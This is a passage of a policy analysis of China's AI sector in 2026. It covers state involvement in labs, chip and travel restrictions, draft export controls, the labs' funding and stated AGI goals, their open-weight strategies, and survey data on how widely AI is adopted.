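The state also supports its own AI laboratories. The best known include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Beijing academy was once a leader in building very large models. Its WuDao 2.0, released in 2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Tang Jie, who led that work, also co-founded the private company Z.ai.

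Companies have since overtaken the state labs, at least in scale. By October 2026, only four Chinese models released since mid-2024 had reached two trillion parameters, according to Epoch AI data in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026): Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. If the government were concentrating chips on its own labs, at least one of these models would probably have come from them. However, larger models are not always better, and state labs can do valuable research without building them.

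The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is better evidence for the Jamestown Foundation's view, because its stated purpose is to build general intelligence. It works with Peking and Tsinghua universities, and its director, Song-Chun Zhu, previously worked at UCLA. But the institute represents only one of several approaches that China supports. The congressional commission's bulletin describes this support for different technical routes, including robots and brain-inspired AI, as a deliberate hedge, probably a response to the shortage of advanced chips. Hedging is a sensible way to fund uncertain research, but it divides the money and researchers that a crash programme would concentrate.

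### State shareholders in DeepSeek

In 2026 the state gained a direct stake in DeepSeek, the best-known private lab. The company raised more than $7.4 billion in its first outside funding round, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. Most investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by chief executive Liang Wenfeng. They received no votes and could not sell for five years. Only the national AI fund invested directly in DeepSeek, with voting rights and no such restriction on selling.

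Reuters reported these terms but could not independently verify them, and DeepSeek did not comment. The evidence for wider state investment is firmer. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports, based on details the publication obtained, that powerful state-backed institutions took part in a further round of nearly $16 billion in October. In November, Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reported that official company records list the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom as investors in the partnership behind DeepSeek's second round.

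State investors can learn more about DeepSeek's plans, and the fund's votes could matter in a dispute or a sale. But the structure of the first round left most of the power with Liang, who reportedly put in about $3 billion of his own money. The other investors in the second round included Tencent, which develops competing models, and several ordinary venture capital firms. The AI fund's entire $8.2 billion is about half of what DeepSeek raised in that round.

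A shareholding would be much better evidence of a central project if the state also used it to move chips or researchers from other labs to DeepSeek, but none of these reports describes the state doing so.

### Pressure to use Chinese chips

The government steers private labs more directly in their choice of chips. After DeepSeek trained its R1 model on Nvidia hardware, Chinese authorities reportedly pushed the company to train its next model on domestic chips. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission bulletin, DeepSeek reportedly struggled with Huawei's Ascend chips because of unstable performance, slow connections between chips and limitations in Huawei's software. This account rests on industry reporting, but RAND also found in mid-2025 that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware, which suggests that the chips were hard to train on.

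This pressure serves self-reliance but slows progress in the short run. A government that cared only about having the best model in 2025 would have let DeepSeek use whatever chips worked. The pressure could still help China compete in the long run. If Beijing expects the United States to cut off more chips, accepting early setbacks on Huawei hardware might give Chinese labs a dependable supply later. RAND describes companies as having to choose between quick progress on models and resilience against sanctions, and officials seem willing to give up some speed for resilience.

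Chinese leaders have been more relaxed about how labs train their models. According to the bulletin, by April 2026 they had not put similar pressure on companies to stop distillation, which means training on the outputs of stronger models. American developers accuse several Chinese labs of distilling their models on a large scale. Relying on American models would fit poorly with a strict policy of self-reliance, but it helps the labs keep up.

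### Limits on researchers and foreign buyers

In 2026 China began requiring some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get permission before travelling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, which draws on unnamed sources. China had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned companies. Some private AI engineers previously had to report their trips but did not always need approval.

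The limits then broadened. On 15 September the government introduced exit bans for people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Two weeks later Bloomberg, again citing unnamed sources, reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

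These measures are the best evidence that Beijing now sees AI researchers as a strategic asset. They don't show a central research effort, because the researchers stay with their employers, which still compete with each other. The measures may even slow the labs down. The Straits Times warns that the rules could make recruitment harder and push ambitious engineers to leave China earlier in their careers.

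The government also forced Meta to reverse its $2 billion deal to buy Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. The companies agreed to the deal in December 2025 and had to undo it after a commerce ministry review and a security review under the National Development and Reform Commission. The Financial Times reported that authorities barred two of the founders from leaving China during the investigation. Reversing the deal kept Manus's technology and talent from an American company, but it did not give the technology to a Chinese frontier lab.

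### The October 2026 draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). Alex Colville writes in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that the banned technologies would include AI that is good at writing and running malicious code, models trained on the most sensitive national data, and frontier agents for use in the military or core government work.

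The technologies that need licences include the weights, source code and architecture of frontier models. A model would qualify by meeting any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as overall performance, usage or safety.

The first test had no immediate effect. ChinaTalk reports that, as of 20 October, the largest known Chinese training runs had used only about a fifth of its compute threshold. The second test already covered four models, and the third is broad enough to cover many more.

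The proposed controls would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or scientific papers. New open-source releases of restricted technology would need a licence, but the commerce ministry promises an automatic one, which would let the export go ahead once registered, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and online services. Installing a restricted model overseas would count as an export, although a Chinese company using its own foreign servers might also get an automatic licence.

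Only the registration requirement took effect at once. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance. They also have to register a change of ownership or control from a Chinese to a foreign party, which would cover a deal like Manus's. The list was still a draft when Jincheng Tongda & Neal wrote about it in mid-November.

The commerce ministry says the controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. That explanation fits the ban on hacking tools, but it fits less well with the controls on chip design and on methods for combining different makers' chips in one cluster. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* argues that these technologies pose no risk of misuse and that Beijing mainly wants control and leverage. ChinaTalk sees two purposes, protecting intellectual property and protecting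 state security, and notes that Xi has described the first as part of the second.

None of the controls would help a lab train a better model. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) predicts that the limits on very large models will hamper development, since Alibaba and others are planning even larger ones. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish their models before the final list appears, because the controls would not apply to technology already in the public domain.

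The exemption, like the labs' open releases, suggests that Beijing does not regard today's models as decisive weapons. But officials would gain the power to withhold approval later, and Reuters reported in July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. If officials began refusing licences for the strongest open models, the case that the state is running a race would be considerably stronger.

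### Could there be a secret project?

In the summer of 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* explored what might happen once a Chinese lab matches Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. In one scenario, the lab releases the model openly. In another, ministries get access first, then trusted companies, and consumers only later and in a limited form. In the last, the model is kept secret inside laboratories and ministries, and the public hears only rumours. ChinaTalk considers all of these scenarios plausible, but they are hypothetical, not reports of an existing programme.

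Chan says that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for defence and attack. They can have a strong interest in AI without running a frontier lab, particularly when many of the best Chinese models are free to download. The Five-Year Plan emphasises drones and other unmanned systems, and calls for faster transfer of civilian technology to the military, according to the congressional commission's bulletin. This suggests that the armed forces expect to adapt much of what private companies build.

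A small secret project would be easy to miss, but one large enough to overtake the Americans would be much harder to hide. Matching the compute used to train Grok 4 would take about 25 times as much as the largest known Chinese training runs used, and leading Chinese companies already say they are short of chips. The project would also need many experienced researchers, most of whom work for companies that would notice if they left. Evidence from late 2026 shows the Chinese government watching these researchers more closely and buying a stake in one of their employers, but it does not show the researchers moving to a common project.

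## How are China's leading labs organised, and what do they say they are building?

China's leading AI labs have different origins. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot and Z.ai are start-ups that raised venture capital, and Alibaba and ByteDance are internet groups that pay for AI out of their other businesses. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba say they are aiming for AGI, and Z.ai's founder and Alibaba's chief executive also talk about superintelligence. Of these labs, DeepSeek has acted most consistently with what its founder says. The start-ups all have far less money than their American rivals.

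### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023 out of the AI research unit at High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using computer models. The fund's wealth let DeepSeek turn away outside investors until 2026. Liang owned nearly 90% of the company before its first funding round in June, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. After the second round in the autumn, he still owned 67.4%, and the company's implied value was $86 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026).

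Many of the new shareholders are industrial companies. Tencent put about 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) into the first round and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, according to ITHome's *消息称 DeepSeek 将完成 1000 亿元融资，投前估值仍为约 5000 亿元* (2026). The national AI fund had at one stage planned to lead the round but contributed only about $150 million, or 2% of the total. State-owned investors as a group have since become more important, supplying more than a fifth of the money in the second round, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*.

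DeepSeek earns most of its revenue from businesses, which connect their software to its models through an API and pay according to use. ITHome cites reports that DeepSeek's annualised revenue has passed $1 billion. The company is preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market in 2027.

DeepSeek had only about 200 employees in early 2025. In June 2026 it announced plans to at least double every department, and in September the head of one team advertised about 150 openings, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026). Its working culture is unusual for a Chinese technology company. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, which draws on leaked minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors, describes researchers who rarely work overtime and choose their own projects for about half their time.

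### Moonshot and Z.ai

Yang Zhilin, a former Tsinghua University professor who had worked at Google and Meta, founded Moonshot in early 2023. By September 2026 the company had raised more than $5.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*. Its investors include Alibaba, Tencent, state-owned China Mobile and HSG (formerly Sequoia Capital China). Alibaba and Tencent therefore own parts of a company whose models compete with theirs, and Tencent also owns part of DeepSeek.

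Moonshot had about 300 employees in 2025. Its sales rose sharply after it released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Annual recurring revenue, typically a recent month's subscriptions and usage fees multiplied by twelve, was $300 million in June and $1 billion by the autumn. People familiar with the company expected $2 billion by December, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. Investors valued Moonshot at about $50 billion in its last private round, and it plans to list in Hong Kong in early 2027. It has had to move its legal home from the Cayman Islands to mainland China because Beijing wants companies to give up offshore holding structures before they list, as wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden* explains.

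Z.ai came out of a laboratory at Tsinghua, where its founder Tang Jie is a professor of computer science. It had fewer than 900 employees in mid-2025 and listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, the first developer of large language models to do so. It now publishes accounts, so outsiders know more about its finances than about DeepSeek's or Moonshot's. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of 954 million yuan ($142 million), five times as much as a year earlier, and lost about 2 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026).

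Z.ai's revenue was growing very fast by August. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) puts its annual recurring revenue that month at $1.6 billion, or about $133 million a month, almost as much as it had made in the whole first half. Its shares rose 2,000% in less than six months, and in June the company was briefly worth more than HK$1 trillion (about $128 billion). By late November the shares had fallen more than 85% from the peak, according to The Business Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). That leaves Z.ai worth less than Moonshot's last private valuation, although that valuation predates the sell-off and may now be too high.

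All of these companies are small next to the American leaders. MiniMax, which also listed in Hong Kong in January, had recurring revenue of about $800 million in August. Its revenue and that of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai total roughly $4.4 billion, about 7% of the $65 billion a year that Anthropic had reached by the end of July.

### Alibaba and ByteDance

Alibaba and ByteDance depend much less on investors' enthusiasm for AI. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and it had revenue of 996 billion yuan ($137 billion) in the year to March 2025, mostly from e-commerce. The team that builds its Qwen models is a small part of a group with more than 100,000 employees. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, its Chinese counterpart Douyin and the Doubao chatbot, is private and has a similarly large workforce. It has said outside investors own about 60% of the company, and its founders and employees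 own the rest.

Both groups have cash, data centres and hundreds of millions of users before they train anything. Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion over three years, more than twice what DeepSeek raised in its two rounds, but that money also pays for data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers.

### What the leaders say they want

At Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, Eddie Wu gave the most explicit Chinese account of a path to superintelligence. He described three stages. In the first, models learn from what people have written. In the second, which he said the industry was then in, they use tools and carry out tasks for people. In the third, they improve themselves and surpass people.

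*How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (Qian, 2026) summarises Wu's argument about the last stage, which is that written data can only take a model as far as people have already gone. AI that operates in the physical world, Wu argues, would constantly get new feedback and could eventually build its own training systems, improve its own data and redesign its own architecture.

Liang talks more about the next technical problem. Elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026) collects 52 second-hand remarks from the investor meeting, some of them reworded. Liang compared the route to AGI to a staircase. The 2025 step was chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, and the 2026 step is agents. Next comes continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job as an employee does. Liang expects a model with that ability to do everything people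 can, including developing better AI, and places robots at the step after that.

Liang also told investors that DeepSeek would not pursue video generation or world models, which predict how a physical scene will change, and that it treated image understanding as a useful component of products but not as its main research. According to a source in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026), Liang was interested only in making the models more intelligent.

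In a letter to Z.ai's staff on 11 July 2026, Tang Jie announced a two-year "Touch High" plan that puts AGI ahead of short-term sales. Tang wrote that "Anything short of the summit is failure", as translated in The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"*. The plan covers tasks that take weeks or longer, large teams of cooperating agents, models that train themselves, and safety.

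Tang's idea of AGI is also unusually demanding. According to OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나*, it means the sum of all human intelligence, including the ability to create original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. Most people would call that superintelligence. Wu's threshold of 80% of human capabilities is far lower, so two Chinese executives who both promise AGI may be promising systems that would arrive years apart.

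### Do the money and the hiring match?

DeepSeek's choices suggest that its founder's main aim is not to get rich from a chatbot. The company has passed up a lot of easy business. In 2025, when its chatbot was famous around the world, it considered shutting its consumer products because it put so little effort into them. It also plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's most advanced AI chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Zaobao's *DeepSeek拟融资至少800亿人民币 腾讯等参与投资*.

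Some evidence suggests that DeepSeek also has commercial aims. It is hiring product staff, expanding the teams that build agents and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Mint reports that some investors have pushed it to find more ways to charge users. The work on agents is hard to classify, because agents are both the industry's best product and the current step in Liang's plan. Liang called coding agents the most important work at present, and said that the next model was meant first to be useful to DeepSeek's own developers.

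Z.ai spent 2.1 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2026, more than twice its revenue. This fits Tang's words, but one promise in his letter is hard to reconcile with the accounts. National Business Daily's *“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光* (2026) reports that Tang planned to put on the order of 10 billion yuan into mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it makes a decision. At the first-half rate, Z.ai would spend only about 8.5 billion yuan on all its research and development in two years. Unless the company raises much more money, the plan remains an aspiration.

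The timing of Tang's letter also suggests that he was writing partly for shareholders. 36Kr's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026) notes that the first restrictions on selling Z.ai's shares ended on 8 July, three days before the letter. On 10 July MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, responded to market turbulence with a letter promising to take no pay until the company achieved AGI. A distant and enormous goal helps a company appeal to investors when its current losses are large. Both founders may be sincere, but such letters are weaker evidence of it than the $3 billion that Liang personally put into DeepSeek.

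Alibaba's spending is the least informative about its motives, since a company that wanted only to rent out computing power would also build data centres. ByteDance has invested in world models, which it regards as one route to AGI, according to Qian. World models could also improve its video products, so this research could have more than one motive too.

The labs' ambitions are larger than their size suggests. Liang told investors that DeepSeek believes in scaling, the idea that larger models trained with more compute work better, and that it had made its models only as large as its resources allowed. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that he also named computing power as the biggest constraint. DeepSeek's two funding rounds raised about $23 billion, while OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Straits Times'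 *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*.

Research culture may be another limit. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that Chinese researchers still preferred problems that someone had already shown to be solvable. He gave continual learning as one example of work that people avoided, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Liang has chosen to tackle this problem next, and DeepSeek's practice of leaving researchers half their time for their own ideas looks like a sensible way to do it.

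### Automating AI research

Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does more of that research. To build a new model, researchers think of an improvement, write the code, prepare training data, run experiments and judge the results. A lab can automate any one of these steps and still need people for the others. The process becomes recursive only when the better model speeds up work on its successor. Progress may never become explosive, and it could do so only if the process no longer had to wait for people.

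Qian finds Chinese work on several of these steps. MiniMax claimed in February 2026 that AI was generating 80% of its newly committed code. In September 2025, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, published a system that records agents as they use tools and feeds the recordings straight back into training. The institute called this a "self-evolving closed loop" and claimed that the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network architectures in two days.

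Neither figure shows how much faster research has become. Programmers can hand over 80% of their code and still spend most of their time deciding what to build, waiting for experiments and finding mistakes. Finding 100 architectures in two days is fast, but what matters is whether any of them still works better than the standard design in a large, expensive model. Qian thinks that by most technical readings both organisations are trying to achieve recursive self-improvement. That fairly describes their direction, though a company that only wanted to sell a good coding assistant would do much of the same work.

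Qian mainly argues that Chinese researchers imagine the loop differently from American ones. People in Silicon Valley usually picture software that writes better software. Many prominent Chinese scientists expect general intelligence to require a body, so their loop runs from a model that understands images and sound, through a world model, to a robot that acts and learns from the results. Alibaba has released a model for robots called RynnBrain, and local governments have funded "boot camps" where hundreds of robots practise tasks and generate data. This kind of loop would probably be slow, because a robot can repeat a physical task only so many times in a day.

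Qian suggests that the theory appeals partly because it suits China's resources. Factories and robots count for more if the outcome depends on contact with the physical world than if it depends on coding automation, which would give a large advantage to the country with the most chips. The scientists may well believe the theory anyway. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua was working on embodied AI in the 1980s, long before anyone restricted chip sales.

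Qian's latest examples date from early 2026, when Chinese labs rarely talked about recursive self-improvement and few researchers presented coding as the key to AGI. Leading founders have since moved closer to the American view. Liang's later staircase puts self-improvement before robots and has no step for world models. In a July letter, Tang proposed factories for synthetic data, models that learn by competing with each other, and systems that rewrite their own code inside a secure test environment. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that in November Tang called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight.

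These are mostly plans. Chinese labs have automated a great deal of coding and some of the work on data and model design, but there is no good evidence that any of them has automated the whole research process. Liang said that nobody had yet found a good method for continual learning, a step that DeepSeek places before self-improvement. Experiments also require chips, and OhmyNews reports that Tang believes American companies are building clusters of one or two million chips specifically so that models can train themselves. If Tang is right, the shortage of compute will hurt Chinese labs more as the rest of the research process is automated.

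### Why most labs release their weights

A company that gives away its main product needs to benefit in some other way, such as by building its reputation. DeepSeek was almost unknown outside the industry until it released its models openly. Liang told investors that openness also gives employees a sense of achievement and holds the company together. He described keeping the team stable as the one thing DeepSeek could not compromise on. Openness also brings official approval, since Xi Jinping called for open-source development at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference.

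Labs can still earn money from very large models after releasing the weights, because these models are hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even with each one compressed to half a byte, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than any single AI chip has. Most customers would rather pay someone to run the model, and its developer is often the obvious choice. In February 2025 DeepSeek calculated that a day of service on its R1 model, which anyone could download, was worth $562,027, more than six times what it cost to provide. Z.ai earned 86.5% of its revenue from API services in the first half of 2026.

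Liang thinks DeepSeek's size helps, because small start-ups can't run its models well enough to compete with it and large companies find the effort hard to organise. He also argued that AI might eventually account for 10% of GDP, so even a small share would be worth a fortune, and that giving some of that value away improves the chance of building AGI. The argument depends on DeepSeek being content with moderate profits. Liang accepted that open release would hurt a company that wanted to charge a hundred times its costs.

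Open weights also help Chinese labs reach foreign customers they couldn't serve directly. An American hospital might never send patient records to a server in Beijing, but it could run the same model on its own machines or rent it from an American cloud company. Running models on other organisations' hardware also eases the labs' shortage of chips. Demand for K3 strained Moonshot's computing capacity, and the company held talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting the model and sharing the revenue. Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı* reports that Z.ai has admitted its service suffers at busy times and is considering similar arrangements abroad.

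American policy may have encouraged this openness. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) studied how often developers on the code-sharing site GitHub copied software projects around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. It used projects unrelated to language models as a comparison. Weekly copies of projects related to language models rose by an average of 0.143 per project among developers the researchers classed as Chinese, and by 0.012 among those classed as American.

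The result fits the idea that Chinese developers turn to open AI when access to foreign technology looks uncertain. But the researchers guessed each developer's country from the time of day, assigning everything up to hour 17 to China and the rest to the United States. If the clock is UTC, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group includes the European working day and the New York morning. DeepSeek also released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the four events, so developers may have been reacting to the model rather than the export controls.

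Jin and colleagues also found that China's output of papers on efficient AI grew relative to America's after the 2022 controls. They compared numbers of papers, not shares, so a general boom in Chinese AI research would produce some of this increase. They claim only an association. More importantly, developers copy a project because they want to use it, so the study can't show why Liang or Yang chose to publish a model. The labs' own explanations and their shortage of computing power are better evidence of their reasons.

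The large groups are more selective about which models they publish. Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models but offered Qwen3-Max, its 2025 flagship, only as a service, and ByteDance has kept its main Doubao models closed. Both own clouds and already have many customers, so they gain less from free publicity and lose more if a rival cloud sells their best model at a lower price. Publishing smaller models lets them attract developers while keeping the strongest one from rivals. Liang told investors that DeepSeek would not hold back its best models in this way, and that it publishes the same models it runs itself. A stock market listing will test that policy, because the new shareholders may want more than a moderate profit.

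## Has AI spread through China's economy as planned?

AI has spread quickly among Chinese consumers and much more slowly through Chinese companies. More than half the population uses generative AI, but only about a tenth of the larger manufacturers use large models. The economic case for AI Plus depends mostly on how far companies change the way they work.

### Why spread can matter more than invention

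Economists call steam power, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because firms in almost every industry can use them and they keep improving for decades. Much of the gain comes late. When American factories first bought electric motors, many put one large motor in place of the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. Productivity rose strongly only in the 1920s, after factories had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor to suit the work. The country that invents a technology need not gain the most from it, because any country can buy or copy an invention but each firm has to do its own reorganising.

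Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, applies this idea to the rise and fall of states in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries, rather than by dominating the most important new industry of their time, as is commonly believed. This spread, he argues, depends more on a large supply of ordinary engineers than on a few brilliant scientists.

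Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. He credits Britain's early lead more to the use of iron machinery across many trades than to its cotton exports. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy as its firms spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across industries. In the late twentieth century, Japan overtook American companies in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States used computers more widely and trained more software engineers, and Japan never became the larger economic power.

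Ding's history covers only three cases, and each played out over decades, which gave other countries time to copy the technology. If AI soon does most of the work of improving AI, the leading country could pull far ahead before any country has reorganised its factories, and those cases would be a poor guide. AI Plus makes most sense if progress is slower than that.

Ding doubts that China is good at spreading technology through its economy, and has written of its "diffusion deficit". Sheehan disagrees, arguing that over the past 20 years China has been very effective at using the spread of technology to move into more valuable production, from factory upgrades to internet services.

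### How many people use AI

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the official body that measures internet use, counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, a usage rate of 42.8% (Zhang, 2026, *China's generative AI users hit 602 million in 2025*). That was almost two and a half times as many users as a year earlier. By the end of June 2026, the total had passed 700 million and the usage rate had passed 50% (Xinhua, 2026, *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million*).

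Most use is light. In the June figures, 76% of users asked AI questions and 32.5% used it for work summaries, meeting minutes or slides, according to Global Times' *China's generative AI user base exceeds 700 million in H1*.

Microsoft's estimate for China is far lower. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product at 16.4% in China and 31.3% in the United States. Microsoft bases these estimates on anonymised data from its own software, adjusted for differences in devices and internet access. Since the first half of 2025, the share had risen by one percentage point in China and five in the United States. The American share rose again to 33.0% in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

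Microsoft's Chinese figure is roughly 160 million people, about a quarter of CNNIC's count. Forsal.pl's *Sztuczna inteligencja* reports that Microsoft includes even people who visited an AI tool only once, so a stricter definition can't explain the difference. But Microsoft tracks only 19 tools, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that its coverage is limited in parts of China. Microsoft probably misses the domestic phone apps through which many Chinese people use AI, so the official count is likely closer to the truth. Microsoft's advantage is that it uses one method for both countries, but that method works less well in China.

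China Innovation Watch (2026) compares CNNIC's 42.8% rate of AI use with an American rate of 54.6%. The American figure matches a 2025 survey of people aged 18 to 64, while the Chinese figure is a share of the whole population, including children. If nine in ten Chinese users were aged 15 to 64, the rate for that group would have been about 56%. On this evidence, people in the two countries use AI at similar rates.

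### How many companies use it

The results of company surveys depend even more on the question asked. The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% said yes from December 2025 to May 2026. Until November 2025, the bureau had asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. The Minneapolis Fed points out that the rate doubled when the bureau began asking about any business function.

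Larger American firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the same survey, found that the 18% of firms using AI accounted for 32% of employment. Most of them used it in three or fewer functions. A separate survey of executives found that 78% of American firms used some form of AI at about the same time, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026).

The main Chinese figure covers manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million). More than 30% of them had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to the industry ministry's data in CGTN. American manufacturers were below the national average of 18%, according to Modern Distribution Management's *Census*. These data do not show which country's manufacturers use AI more, because the American survey includes tiny workshops that the Chinese figure leaves out, and counts only AI use in the past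 two weeks.

There is less evidence about government use. Local governments and state-owned companies rushed to install DeepSeek's model in early 2025. A few months later, Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, carried an assessment that described this adoption as "shallow, narrow, and slow". Sheehan cites it as a reality check. An office can announce that it has installed a model long before its staff change how they handle applications or complaints.

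### Inside the factories

Chinese sources give at least five adoption rates for manufacturing, ranging from about 10% to more than 70%:

- **10.6%** of larger manufacturers used large models in their business in the first half of 2026, according to Ma and Wang (2026), in *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%*.
- **More than 30%** of larger manufacturers had adopted some kind of AI, by the industry ministry's count.
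- **34.2%** was the rate of AI use in priority applications, which Ma and Wang report had risen by 5.5 percentage points from the previous year.
- **47.5%** was the industrial adoption rate found by the research company IDC, up from 9.6% a year earlier. China Innovation Watch notes that the economic planning agency cites this figure.
- **More than 70%** was the rate in pilot factory applications, according to Caixin Global (2026).

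The highest figure describes factories that officials chose as examples, so it is a poor guide to other factories. The fivefold rise in one year in IDC's figures is also hard to reconcile with the slow growth in the other data. The first two figures are the most informative because they count ordinary companies. Together they suggest that about two-thirds of manufacturers with AI do not use large models. These manufacturers probably use older kinds of AI, such as systems that inspect parts with cameras.

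The ministry's figure was "more than 30%" at the end of 2025. It was still "more than 30%" in July 2026, according to Wei's (2026) *陸上半年AI開源大模型全球下載量破100億次 智慧算力年增177％*, and after mid-October, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan*. The true rate could have risen, say from 31% to 38%, without changing the wording, but officials would probably have announced it if it had reached 40%.

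By December 2025, 89.6% of major industrial firms had made digital upgrades, according to ECNS's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026), so a lack of basic digital equipment is not the main obstacle to AI adoption.

*China steps up efforts to advance AI-assisted manufacturing*, a People's Daily Online article, gives a small example of why the next step takes longer. Textile workshops use large fans to control temperature and humidity, and workers usually adjust them by hand. Shandong Jinxin Air Conditioning Group fitted its fans with sensors and trained a system on the data, so the fans now adjust the airflow automatically. The company's chairman says this also cut maintenance cycles by 40%. The system doesn't need a frontier model, but it works only for fans. A dye works or foundry would have to install different sensors, collect new data and test the result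 on its own machines.

AI has spread faster in office work, where employees can use chatbots without changes to the production line. Production's share of AI applications rose from 19.9% in 2024 to 25.9% in 2025 but remained well below the shares of research and marketing (Zhu, 2026, *China's AI growth continues, with adoption gradually shifting toward industrial applications*).

The government's plan for manufacturing is meant to make such projects easier to copy. In CSET's translation, its targets for 2027 are 1,000 industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets and 500 typical applications for other firms to adopt. Officials can count these, so they will probably announce success. But China has hundreds of thousands of larger manufacturers, and the 500 examples will help only those with the staff and money to follow them.

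### The forecasts of 2025

A week after AI Plus appeared, *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) predicted that the policy would fall short. Singer, who works with Sheehan at the Carnegie Endowment, took the 90% target for 2030 to cover wide areas of the economy, but it applies only to smart devices and agents. Singer's main argument still holds for the broader aim of changing how companies work.

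The argument starts with a comparison to the Internet Plus campaign of 2015. Mobile payments and food delivery apps already worked by then, so companies mostly needed money to sign up users and build delivery networks. AI needs much more adaptation. A hospital, for example, has to fit it to medical procedures, regulations and existing computer systems, which can take years. Singer saw few sources of funding for that work, because venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by nearly 50% in early 2025 and local governments were in debt.

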